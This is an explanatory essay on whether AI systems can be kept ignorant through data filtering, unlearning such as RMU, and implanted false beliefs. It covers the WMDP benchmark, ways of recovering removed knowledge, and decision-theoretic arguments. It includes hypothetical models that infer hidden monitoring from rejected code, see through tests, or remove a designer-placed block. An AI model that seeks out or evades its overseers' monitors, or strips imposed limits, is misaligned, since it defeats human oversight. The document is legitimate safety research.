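# Can AI Systems Be Kept Ignorant? The Pull Toward Accurate Beliefs and the Limits of Unlearning and Implanted Falsehoods

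## What it means to keep an AI system ignorant

Imposed ignorance means that a developer has deliberately caused an AI system to lack some true belief or hold a false one. Several proposals for making AI safer depend on it. Most experiments on it concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. Researchers use three main methods: filtering the training data, removing knowledge from a trained model, and training a model to accept a falsehood.

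Data filtering means removing text on a topic before training so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and withheld text on dual-use biology (knowledge with both legitimate and harmful applications), including virology, from some of them. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspect terms, about 8% of the main training documents. The filtered models matched an unfiltered one on general knowledge and scored near chance on the harder of two tests of dangerous biology.

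Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, some knowledge. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) started with Zephyr-7B, a model that answered 63.7% of their four-option biology questions correctly. They trained it further with a method called RMU, which pushes the model's internal activity on hazardous text toward a random direction while keeping its activity on ordinary text the same. Its accuracy on the biology questions fell to 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing, and its accuracy on a broad test of general knowledge fell by one point.

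Belief implantation means training or editing a model so that it treats a chosen false statement as true. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested a method called synthetic document finetuning, or SDF. The researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 40,000 machine-written documents that took a falsehood for granted, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. One such falsehood was that the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022. When the falsehood was plausible, as this one was, the model usually answered and reasoned as if it were true.

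### What a model knows and what it believes

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. When used, it also receives a prompt containing the user's question, the developer's instructions and any documents or search results. A fact can reach the model's answer from either place, but data filtering affects only the weights. O'Brien and colleagues tested filtered models on 1,000 questions written from the abstracts of biology papers, and the models did well once the relevant abstract was in the prompt. Saying that a model does not know virology therefore describes only its weights, since the same model can use the contents of a virology paper included in its prompt.

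Belief is harder to define, and researchers mostly define it by behaviour. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) say a model "believes" something when it behaves as if it does. But the behaviour has to be consistent. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F should give that figure when asked, and should also write it into the code for a smart oven when nobody has mentioned cake temperatures. Slocum and colleagues call this belief depth, the degree to which an implanted belief behaves like ordinary knowledge. They assess it by how widely the model applies the belief, how well the belief survives challenge, and whether the model represents it internally the way it represents true statements.

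By that standard, stating a falsehood in the prompt does rather little. When Sutradhar and Roger gave an unmodified 8-billion-parameter model a false fact in its prompt, the model sometimes went along with it but almost always named the prompt as its source. A person who says "according to the handout" has not necessarily come to believe the handout. (Their paper is an attempt to train that habit away, so that one model will treat whatever fact the prompt supplies as its own knowledge.)

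A model's knowledge and beliefs are harder to find and delete than a file. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that language models have no crisp beliefs to check, only a collection of "belief-like behavioral tendencies". Knowledge is also hard to check, because a model that fails to answer may lack the fact or may merely fail to produce it. Researchers have never quite settled which of the two they mean by unlearning. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the ability to selectively "forget or suppress" knowledge, which covers both. The Center for AI Safety's summary of *The WMDP Benchmark* presents unlearning as removing hazardous knowledge from the model altogether. In the paper itself, Li and colleagues more carefully allow that their unlearning method, RMU,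 "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", since it alters only three layers of the network.

### What developers want ignorance for

The most common reason to keep an AI system ignorant is to deny knowledge to people who would misuse the model. Developers normally train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding prompts, called jailbreaks, that get around the refusals. Li and colleagues argue that unlearning makes a model safer because even a successful jailbreak can't extract knowledge the model no longer has. This kind of ignorance fails when a person extracts the knowledge anyway or puts it back, regardless of the system's own goals. Anyone who can download a model's weights can try to restore the knowledge by training the model on the missing subject. When unlearning works, honest virologists and security engineers also lose the model's help, so Li and colleagues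 suggest that companies serve the unrestricted model to users they have vetted.

A developer may instead be worried about the system itself. Suppose a company suspects that a model it uses for programming might one day work against it, so it doesn't want the model to know how the company monitors its work. The model has all the documents, tools and computing time it needs for programming, and the attempt to keep it ignorant fails if it comes across this information or works it out, even without an outsider's involvement.

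The two purposes lead to different readings of the same evidence. O'Brien and colleagues observe that a filtered model with a search tool probably gives a malicious user little extra help, because that user could have run the search without the model. That seems right if the goal is to prevent misuse, but it doesn't help the company in the example, whose problem is that the model can search.

Finally, a developer may want to give a system a false picture for the length of a test. A model that recognises a test may behave well during it and badly afterwards, so the developer may want it to believe that no test is under way. Researchers also implant beliefs to build "model organisms", which are models deliberately given a flaw or circumstance for study. Ignorance of this sort only has to last as long as the experiment. But it can fail without anyone noticing, because a model that sees through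 the story and plays along may produce the same transcript as a well-behaved model that believed it. Sutradhar and Roger also cite findings that SDF sometimes degrades a model in ways unrelated to the implanted fact. When that happens, the results may be poor evidence about the model the company deploys.

Their own preliminary attempt to use implanted beliefs in alignment audits had a negative result because the small model they studied often already acted as if it believed an ordinary honeypot prompt (one that stages a tempting chance to misbehave), so there was little disbelief to overcome. That will probably change as models get better at spotting staged situations, which is also when implanted false beliefs would be useful.

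### WMDP, the standard test of hazardous knowledge

Li et al. and O'Brien et al. both tested their models on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which Li et al. published in 2024. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, and cost over $200,000 to develop. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

WMDP is a proxy test because a public exam on how to build a weapon would itself be dangerous. Its question writers asked instead about the precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge. They sort knowledge into general science that a model should keep, expert material such as advanced virology, and actual weapons information, and they test only the expert material. This approach assumes that a model without the expert material cannot supply the weapons information either. There is some evidence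 for this. The Center for AI Safety reports that unlearning based on the public material also removed knowledge tested by a private set of more hazardous questions.

Li and colleagues write that a low score on WMDP suggests a model lacks the knowledge it would need to help with an attack, but a high score does not show that a model is dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps. WMDP measures recall of facts, not laboratory skill, tool use, or the ability to interpret an image of a failed experiment.

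The test is also easy to game. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer, which requires no knowledge of biology, scores 46% on the biology questions. They had trained their own unfiltered model only until it reached 50%, so a fairly knowledgeable model scored just four points higher on the public version of the test. They therefore made two stricter versions. One discards every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which leaves 868. The other has 1,076 questions and hides the options, instead measuring the probability the model assigns to each candidate answer separately.

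The longest-answer figure also bears on the unlearning result. A model that had lost only its knowledge of virology could still favour long answers and score well above chance, but Zephyr-7B scored 31.2% after unlearning. RMU may have disrupted the model's handling of anything that looks like hazardous biology rather than deleting facts. This would fit with another result from Li and colleagues, in which a larger unlearned model produced gibberish when they attacked it with an automated jailbreak.

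Researchers still use WMDP. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) compares a new unlearning method with RMU on the biology and cybersecurity questions, again on Zephyr-7B and on Microsoft's Phi-1.5, which has only 1.3 billion parameters. The evidence is still weak in this respect, because the worry is about capable systems and many of the measurements come from small ones. A standard WMDP score also measures only what a model answers with no helpful documents in its prompt and no further training, so researchers have to test separately whether the knowledge can come back.

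### How ignorance comes undone

An outsider can deliberately restore removed knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested this on their own models, training them for up to 10,000 steps on about 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the kind of literature they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted relearning far better than models with safeguards added after training. They report that in earlier work, attackers could consistently undo such safeguards within several hundred steps. That is very little training for learning a specialist subject from nothing, so fast recovery is good evidence that most of the knowledge stayed in the weights.

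A model can also regain knowledge while learning something else. O'Brien and colleagues repeated the same training with ordinary Wikipedia text in place of the biology text. Their filtered models gained no dangerous knowledge from it, but models that relied on circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal response to harmful text, quickly lost their protection. The Wikipedia text was not about biology, so it presumably taught these models nothing hazardous and only weakened whatever was suppressing the knowledge they already had. A company that keeps training a model on harmless material after release could accidentally remove the protection in the same way.

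The system can also seek the knowledge itself, by searching for it, asking someone, running an experiment or reasoning from what it already knows. None of the experiments above tests this. The questions with an abstract in the prompt come closest, but there the experimenters had already found the right passage and given it to the model.

The claim that a capable system would not stay ignorant is about knowledge the system recovers as a by-product or by seeking it. Attacks by outsiders matter to that claim mainly because they show how much knowledge was left to recover. If a model regains a subject after a few hundred steps of training, it was never very ignorant of that subject, no matter who does the training.

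For a system to overcome its ignorance by its own efforts, four things have to happen, and each depends on the one before.

1. The knowledge matters to the system's tasks. A model that writes marketing copy has no use for dual-use virology and no occasion to miss it. A model that helps to design vaccines does.
2. The system notices the gap or the falsehood. It may run into a question it cannot answer, or find that an implanted belief leads to predictions that turn out wrong. A model can also be ignorant of something without any sign of it, and then it has no reason to look.
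3. The truth is within reach, through a search tool, a helpful user, an experiment or inference. Filtering out every document that states a fact may not be enough, because, as Barez and colleagues warn, models may combine pieces of information that look harmless separately.
4. The system keeps what it finds. A model that looks something up in one conversation normally loses it when the conversation ends, unless the system saves a note or the developer later trains on the transcript. With an implanted falsehood, keeping the truth means that the correction still governs the model's behaviour the next time the subject comes up.

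By-product recovery can skip the first two links, because the training restores the knowledge whether or not the system has a use for it or suspects that it is missing.

The chain looks fragile, and for a single task it may well be. Whether it stays fragile depends mostly on the fourth link. Let $p$ be the chance that one task carries a system through the first three links. If the system keeps whatever it finds, the chance that it has recovered the knowledge after $n$ independent tasks is

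$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If $p$ is 1%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of recovery after 300 tasks is about 95%. Without lasting memory or further training, the system would begin its next task as ignorant as it began the first.

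## Why a capable system would be pushed toward accurate beliefs

A system could pass through all four links by luck, but there are two reasons to expect it to do better than luck. First, training corrects a model's mistaken predictions, whatever the model's goals. Second, an agent can usually achieve more of its goals if it knows more, so agents with very different goals all have reason to make their model of the world more accurate. This second claim is called convergent accuracy. It is separate from the effect of training, which would push even a model with no goals toward accuracy.

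### How training corrects errors

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text. If it gives probability $q$ to the token that comes next, its loss is $-\ln q$, which is about 0.1 when $q$ is 0.9 and about 4.6 when $q$ is 0.01. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the loss. A model that predicts 450°F as the temperature for baking cakes will incur extra loss on ordinary recipes until that prediction changes.

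In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that training corrects a system's beliefs more reliably than its goals. There is roughly one right answer to the question of what the environment is like, and training pushes a system toward it because "reality hits back at your wrong predictions". Goals get no comparable correction, because a model with the wrong goal may do as well as one with the right goal in every situation that training covers. Yudkowsky concludes that a system's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour will. His argument is mainly about goals, but it also suggests that imposed ignorance is hard to maintain, since a developer who implants a falsehood is trying to preserve the kind of error that training is good at removing.

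He adds that training also repairs a faulty way of forming beliefs, which may matter more than correcting individual errors. A model that has become good at inference in general can apply that skill to subjects absent from its training data, which correcting individual errors alone would not make possible.

For a language model in training, though, "reality" is whatever text the developer supplies. Filtering removes the text on a subject, so the model makes few predictions about it and incurs little loss for being ignorant. SDF trains the model on thousands of documents that assume a falsehood, which pushes it toward the falsehood because failing to predict it raises the loss. Training therefore works against the developer only if other text, in the same data or in later training, bears on the subject. The amount of such text depends on how closely facts are linked in practice.

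Yudkowsky also gives an example from arithmetic, in which a system that has learned to add is trained to say that 222 + 222 = 555. The training may work on problems like those in the training set, but he expects it to fail on problems far from them. Since 222 is 2 × 111 and 555 is 5 × 111, the exception implies that 4 × 111 equals 5 × 111, and that contradiction will come up in many other sums. The system has to keep the exception separate from the rest of its arithmetic or get those sums wrong.

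Yudkowsky uses this as an analogy for corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. He makes no claim here about implanting facts, and he reports no experiment. The analogy also fits some falsehoods much better than others. Every sum is evidence about 222 + 222, because the same procedure generates them all. But a model could be wrong about Dustin Johnson in 2022 without getting much else wrong, since golfers' career decisions don't follow from any such procedure.

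### An agent's own reasons to learn

The idea that an AI system would seek knowledge to serve its goals goes back at least to *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. He argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will show certain "drives", and that a system with goals will tend to study how it works and look for ways to improve itself. A system that models its own operation can use facts about how people trained it and how they watch it, including the monitoring that the company hides from its programming model.

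*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) generalises the argument. Some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Even an agent whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay would do better with good judgement and good information. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug. People file their tax returns because they see that not filing would interfere with other things they want, without feeling a drive to file. He quotes Omohundro's definition of drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", and imposing ignorance on a system is one attempt to counteract them.

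Bostrom claims only that agents will value many kinds of information, not all kinds. Learning takes time and storage, and an agent that can consult a reliable expert may have little need to know the subject itself. An agent may also have a final goal that involves not knowing something, or commitments to others that ignorance helps it keep. Bostrom's example of an organism that can do without knowledge is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a rock, fixes itself there for life and digests part of its own brain.

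Bostrom makes a similar point about inconsistent beliefs. A clever bookmaker can exploit a bettor whose probabilities don't add up, but an agent that never bets has little reason to make its probabilities consistent. By the same reasoning, an agent has little reason to correct an implanted falsehood that never gets in the way of its goals. A developer can also try to create some of Bostrom's exceptions. For instance, a company could give its vaccine-design system a human virologist to consult, which would reduce the system's need to learn the subject, though some need would remain if the virologist is slow to reply.

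### Good's theorem

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational agent never expects to do worse by making a free observation before it chooses. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less (Torsell, 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*). Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson and L. J. Savage had reached similar results earlier.

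Suppose the agent must choose one act $A_j$, and the payoff $u_{ij}$ depends on which hypothesis $H_i$ is true. If it chooses at once, it takes the act with the best average payoff, and expects

$$\max_j \sum_i P(H_i)\,u_{ij}.$$

If it first makes an observation with possible results $E_k$, it can choose a different act after each result, and expects

$$\sum_k \max_j \sum_i P(H_i)\,P(E_k\mid H_i)\,u_{ij}.$$

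Looking at evidence before acting can't lower an agent's expected payoff, because the agent can always ignore the result and do what it would have done anyway. The gain is zero when the same act is best whatever the result. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare looking first to letting a government set the best tax rates for each American state separately. Total income can't be lower than under the best single set of national rates, since the government could still choose those rates in every state.

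The proof assumes that making the observation takes no money or time, forgoes no other opportunities, and does not change the events on which the payoffs depend. It also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and updates its probabilities by conditionalization, the standard rule for updating on something learned for certain. Exactly one of the possible results must occur, and the agent must learn which. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) relaxes one of these assumptions by extending the result to agents that update on uncertain evidence.

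Even then, the theorem covers only what the agent *expects*. A free observation can mislead it and leave it worse off.

Philosophers have found cases in which free evidence seems harmful even in expectation, and Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the general conclusion "clearly false". Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in 60 directions. A person who glances at it can tell the hand's position only to within one on either side. Someone offers two bets at 60 cents each, one paying a dollar if the position is odd and the other if it is even. A person who doesn't look should give each bet a 50% chance of winning, so neither is worth buying. Suppose the hand is at 53. A glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities, and two of the three are even, so the person buys the bet on even and loses. A glance leads to the losing bet wherever the hand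 points, so anyone who knows this in advance should refuse to look.

The case depends on evidence that the observer receives without knowing exactly what it is. Philosophers dispute whether that is possible, and the case probably offers a developer little protection. The assumption that looking carries no penalty matters far more in practice. If the company logs its model's searches and shuts down any system that looks for the monitoring scheme, a system can lose everything by looking. The search also changes what the company does, which violates the requirement that an observation not affect the payoffs. Good's theorem therefore gives a system in that position no general reason to look.

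### When checking seems worthless

Suppose plan A pays 10 if some claim H is true and nothing if it is false, while plan B pays 6 either way. The agent's credence in H, meaning the probability it assigns to H, is $p$. Without looking, it expects the larger of $10p$ and 6. If it can learn the truth first, it will choose A when H is true and B when H is false, so it expects $10p + 6(1-p)$, or $6 + 4p$. Learning the truth is therefore worth

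$$V(p) = 6 + 4p - \max(10p,\,6).$$

| Credence in H | Best plan without looking | Expected payoff without looking | Expected payoff when learning the truth first | Value of learning the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | B | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.01 | B | 6 | 6.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | B | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.6 | A or B | 6 | 8.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.99 | A | 9.9 | 9.96 | 0.06 |
| 1 | A | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Now suppose H is true and a developer has trained the agent to reject it. The agent then chooses B and gets 6 instead of 10, losing 4 every time. But it can judge the value of checking only by its own credence in H. At 0.01 it values checking at 0.04, and at zero it values checking at nothing, however large the real loss.

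Certainty also prevents an agent from learning from evidence it did not seek. Under conditionalization, the new credence in a hypothesis H after evidence E is the old credence multiplied by $P(E\mid H)/P(E)$, so a credence of zero stays at zero. An agent that was fully certain H was false could read a correct account of the matter and not change its mind.

Even a small doubt can give an agent reason to check, whereas certainty gives it none. If the same choice comes up 1,000 times and the agent can settle H once at the start, a credence of 0.01 makes checking worth 40 in total, enough to justify a fair amount of effort. A developer who lowers the agent's credence from 0.5 to 0.01 removes most of its motive to check before a single choice, but not before a long run of them. Training can't be assumed to produce exact certainty. Language models don't ordinarily give any possible next token a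 probability of exactly zero, although a token's probability isn't the same as confidence in a statement. The agent in the table is also idealized, and a real model may fail to check something it doubts or check something for no good reason.

An agent that has never thought of H differs from one that is sure H is false. Good's calculation starts with a list of hypotheses and a list of possible results, so an agent whose hypotheses don't include H can't calculate the value of learning about it. For example, a programming model that has never represented the possibility of a hidden monitor has no reason to look specifically for one. It may still have reason to read the company's internal documents, because similar documents have often helped with its work, and it could learn about the monitor from them.

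An agent has a motive to learn a particular fact only if it still has some doubt or can see a gap in its knowledge. After filtering or unlearning, a system that lacks virology but knows the field exists can see what it is missing and estimate what the knowledge would be worth. In theory, implanting a falsehood is better at preventing a system from looking, because a system that confidently believes the falsehood sees no gap. But the falsehood can lead to wrong predictions, which could revive the doubt, depending on how much contrary evidence the system meets.

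### Whether a capable agent can have a hole in its world model

Good's theorem concerns what an agent has reason to do, which may differ from what it does. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) starts instead from what an agent can do, and proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, however its developers built or trained it.

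Richens and colleagues assume an environment with a finite number of states. The agent's action in each state leads to a next state with some fixed probability $P$. The agent always sees which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. They define a world model as a set of estimates $\hat P$ of these transition probabilities. The agent's goals are sequences of up to $n$ sub-goals to achieve in order, or choices between such sequences, and $n$ is called the depth. The agent can be imperfect. If its failure rate is $\delta$, its chance of achieving each goal is at least $1-\delta$ times the best chance any agent could have.

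The proof works by giving the agent choices. To learn how often an action leads to some outcome, an experimenter could, for instance, let the agent aim either for the outcome to happen at most $r$ times in $n$ tries or for it to happen more often than that. A competent agent picks the easier goal. As $r$ varies, the point at which its choice flips reveals roughly how likely the outcome is. Richens and colleagues show that estimates recovered from the agent's choices satisfy

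$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The guarantee tightens as the agent handles longer goals or fails less often, but it applies only to agents that plan ahead. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that optimizes only the immediate result of its next action can be optimal even if its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities.

The bound leaves room for ignorance of rare events, so although a general agent has to contain a world model, that model may lack some of what the developer removed. For an agent with $\delta = 0.5$ and goals of depth 101, the error can be at most 0.1 on a transition that happens half the time. On one that happens 1% of the time, it can be at most about 0.02, which is twice the probability itself, so the bound allows the recovered estimate to be zero. Ruling out an estimate of zero requires a depth of about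 400, or about 4,000 for a transition ten times rarer. Richens and colleagues conclude more generally that an agent that is imperfect or has a limited horizon may not have to learn some low-probability transitions.

A developer may want to remove knowledge of something common, such as everything that happens in one part of the environment. An agent without a model of that part must do badly at some of the goals that depend on it. It may also do worse at goals whose best route runs through that part, because a detour lowers its chance of success. So an agent with a large gap in its model can't be fully general, but it can still be competent at everything that doesn't depend on the missing part. As *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes, a world model doesn't have to capture every aspect of the environment. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained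 kept their general knowledge but did badly on dangerous biology. They seem roughly to fit this description, although nobody has shown that they meet the theorem's conditions.

Richens and colleagues also tested their method for recovering world models on agents in a small random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to them, yet the recovered world models had a low average error. That suggests the result is fairly robust, but the models could still be badly wrong in a few places, because a few bad estimates hardly change an average.

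The theorem assumes that the agent can see the whole state of its environment, so it doesn't cover hidden monitors. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to partly hidden environments and to less general agents. Both papers describe what a competent agent must already contain, and neither shows that an agent with a gap in its model would try to fill it. Richens and colleagues expect that an agent that can't learn a good model in advance will need to do some learning while doing the task. A system is in that situation when a company removes its knowledge of a subject and then gives it work in that subject.

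### Epistemic exclusion

A developer might try to build an agent that doesn't *want* the missing knowledge. Yudkowsky (2015) named this idea "epistemic exclusion", a hypothetical limit that would stop an AI from modeling some part of physical or mathematical reality, or restrict it to a deliberately crude model. An agent that can examine and change itself would also have to not want to model that part, or it might remove the limit. Such a limit could keep an AI from modeling human minds in detail, so that it is less able to manipulate its programmers.

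Yudkowsky asks how anyone could build an AI that was very good at predicting everything in the world except the contents of your basement. This is difficult because the basement affects other things. If it contains a freezer and a workshop, they affect the electricity bill, the deliveries and the noise at weekends. An AI will predict the bill better if it tracks something that rises and falls with the use of the workshop. Yudkowsky worries that under many simple solutions, the AI would build something that wasn't technically a model of the basement but served the same purpose.

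In a harsher, mathematical example, he asks whether there could be a really good mathematician who never knew or cared whether 333 is prime. The digits of 333 add up to 9, so anyone who knows the checking method of casting out nines can see at once that it isn't. The mathematician would have to ignore that method whenever 333 came up. Even then, someone could ask for 3 × (100 + 10 + 1), and working it out would show that 333 is divisible by 3.

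The programming model in the earlier example could build a substitute in the same way. Suppose the company never tells it about the monitor but rejects some of its code after the monitor flags it. A model that learns to predict which code the company will reject has learned much of what the monitor looks for, even if it never learns that a monitor exists. Deleting every document about the monitor wouldn't prevent this, because the information comes from the rejections.

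An agent might also notice the exclusion and become suspicious. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation*, a forum post, imagines an AI whose designers have stopped it from thinking about distant superintelligences that might try to influence it. The AI finds the block and concludes that its designers probably meant well. But it can't rule out that a hostile superintelligence placed the block and is posing as the designers, so it removes the block to make sure. The author admits that this is a single scenario, and it assumes the AI can detect and remove the block. Still, it shows how a gap in an agent's thinking could give the agent a reason to investigate, even if it shares its designers' aims.

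Yudkowsky wrote in 2015 that nobody had investigated how to build an exclusion that would survive an agent's reflection on itself, though he conceded that a practical exclusion might not have to be perfect. The basement is hard because it requires total ignorance of one thing and the best possible predictions about everything else, and a developer with a practical purpose may need neither. The company could accept a programming model that is somewhat worse at predicting which code will pass review, and might not mind if the model has a vague idea that someone checks its work, as long as the model can't tell which checks it could evade.

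## How much unlearning and data filtering really remove

The arguments for a pull toward accuracy rest on the assumption that the developer has already made the system ignorant, but unlearning often fails to do this. It can lower a model's score on a test of hazardous biology to near chance while leaving most of the biology in the weights, where a little further training can restore it. Data filtering works better, at least in the fairly small models researchers have trained to test it.

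### How RMU hides knowledge

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) requires a forget set, which is text on the subject to remove, and a retain set, which is text on other subjects. For biology, Li and colleagues built the forget set from the research papers that the WMDP questions were based on and used Wikipedia text as the retain set. The developer also picks one layer of the network and a random direction $u$ in the space of that layer's activations, the numbers the layer computes from a text and passes to the next layer.

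Let $h(x)$ be the activations that a text $x$ produces in the model during unlearning, and $h_0(x)$ the activations it produces in an untouched copy of the model. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{x\in\text{forget}}\,\lVert h(x)-c\,u\rVert^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in\text{retain}}\,\lVert h(x)-h_0(x)\rVert^2 .$$

The forget term shrinks as the activations on hazardous text get closer to $c\,u$, a fixed point along the random direction $u$. The developer chooses $c$, which sets how far that point is from the origin. The retain term shrinks as the activations on ordinary text get closer to what they were before unlearning. The number $\alpha$ is the weight on the retain term.

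After this training, every virology question produces roughly the same meaningless activations at the chosen layer. The later layers receive little usable information, so the model can barely do better than guessing. The activations for a question about the French Revolution stay almost the same as before.

Neither term measures whether the model still contains facts about viruses. The training changes weights only in the chosen layer and the two before it, so anything the other layers store about virology stays there. To undo RMU, further training only has to weaken the model's tendency to push its activations on hazardous text toward $u$, which is much easier than teaching it virology.

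An earlier form of the method supports this reading. In the first version of their paper, Li and colleagues pushed activations in a direction meant to represent ignorance. They computed it by subtracting the activations for a prompt that began "You are an expert at", followed by a hazardous topic, from those for the same prompt with "a novice" in place of "an expert". This lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%. The random direction, which represents nothing, did about as well, so the drop probably came from disrupting the layer's output rather than making the model resemble a novice. Li and colleagues also found that the earlier method worked better when the retain set was quite unlike the forget set, since text on neighbouring subjects could teach the model the removed knowledge again.

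### Telling hidden knowledge from erased knowledge

A low test score is compatible with both hiding and erasing, so researchers needed a test that looks past the model's answers. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, started by defining erasure. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization dates from 1948, and a developer makes it unlearn this. If the date is really gone, the final weights should be the same, apart from random variation, as they would have been if the true year were 1949. In symbols, if $\theta$ stands for the original weights, $U(\theta)$ for the weights after unlearning, and $Y$ for the correct answer, then

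$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can compute this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger approximated it by retraining. They chose facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and made the model unlearn all of them. Then they retrained it on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. Because the retraining facts reveal nothing about the test facts, any improvement on the test must come from the model regaining the use of facts it still had.

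They ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing. To be confident that the facts in one set were independent of each other, they used random birth years for invented people, which they first taught the model. They tried unlearning with RMU, with gradient difference (which trains the model to predict the forget text badly and the retain text well), and with training on wrong answers. When unlearning had lowered the model's accuracy on other subjects by no more than 5%, retraining brought its accuracy on the test facts to at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same retraining.

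That percentage makes the recovery look somewhat more complete than it is, because a model that guesses gets a quarter of four-option questions right. If the original model scored 70%, 88% recovery would mean a score of about 62%. If we subtract the 25 points available by guessing from both scores, the model has still recovered about 81% of its advantage over chance.

Even unlearning strong enough to ruin a model's other knowledge didn't fully erase the targeted facts. Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU, an unlearning method, until accuracy on subjects the model was supposed to keep fell to 25%, the level of guessing. Retraining still brought back much of its knowledge of the historical dates it was meant to forget.

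In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) recovered knowledge with far less training. They compared the public RMU version of Zephyr-7B with two versions they made themselves. One used negative preference optimization (NPO), which trains a model away from hazardous answers. The other used direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train a model to refuse. They then tried to recover the original model's 64.4% accuracy on the WMDP biology questions.

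| Attempt to recover the knowledge | RMU | NPO | Refusal training (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Finetuning on 10 examples from the retain set | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Finetuning on 5 examples from the forget set | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Removing particular directions from the activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Adding an optimized prefix to the question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |

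The finetuning on ten retain-set examples is the clearest evidence that unlearning hid the knowledge. The retain set contains only material that unlearning is supposed to leave alone, such as general biology. Ten examples of it can't supply the answers to most of 1,273 questions on dangerous biology, so the answers must already have been in the weights. With 1,000 such examples, all three models recovered fully.

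Two of the methods in the table recovered knowledge that unlearning had left behind, without changing the weights. In one, Łucki and colleagues compared the activations of the original and unlearned models on hazardous text, found the average difference at each layer, and cancelled that difference while the unlearned model ran. This restored the RMU model's original accuracy. The other method used a prefix, a string of text found by automated search, that kept the model from recognising a question as hazardous, so the disruption never began.

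By this measure, RMU was no safer than refusal training, which isn't meant to remove knowledge. NPO did better, but it lowered the model's score on a broad test of general knowledge by six points, compared with one point for RMU. In another 2024 paper, Hu and colleagues also reversed unlearning by finetuning on a small amount of loosely related text, which they compared to jogging the model's memory.

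Looking inside the model while it runs is not a reliable check either, and would lead a developer to conclude wrongly that the knowledge was gone. Łucki and colleagues tried to read answers directly from the activations of each layer. On the RMU model, their best accuracy was 31.8%, close to guessing, although the same model reached about 62% after five examples. RMU had disrupted the activations so that they contained almost no trace of the answers, but the weights still held what the model needed to produce those answers.

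### Distillation after unlearning

These results are from 2024 and cover the methods of that time. Researchers have since improved on RMU. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises earlier methods for disturbing activations indiscriminately, and proposes disturbing only selected features. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* reports lower scores than RMU on dangerous biology and cybersecurity for Llama-3-8B and Yi-34B, with slightly better general knowledge. Such scores show that a method suppresses answers more precisely, but they can't show that it erases more knowledge, because RMU's scores were already near chance while the knowledge was still there.

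Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tried to remove the hidden knowledge itself. They first ran an experiment that shows why training a model's outputs isn't enough. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean text, and a second model of the same design on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. When they trained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster, because its weights still contained a great deal of Korean even though it had learned to act as if it knew none.

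Lee and colleagues also trained a fresh network, starting from random weights, to copy the English-only model in the same way. The fresh network learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. Both copies had the same teacher and behaved nearly the same, so the difference in learning speed must have come from their starting weights.

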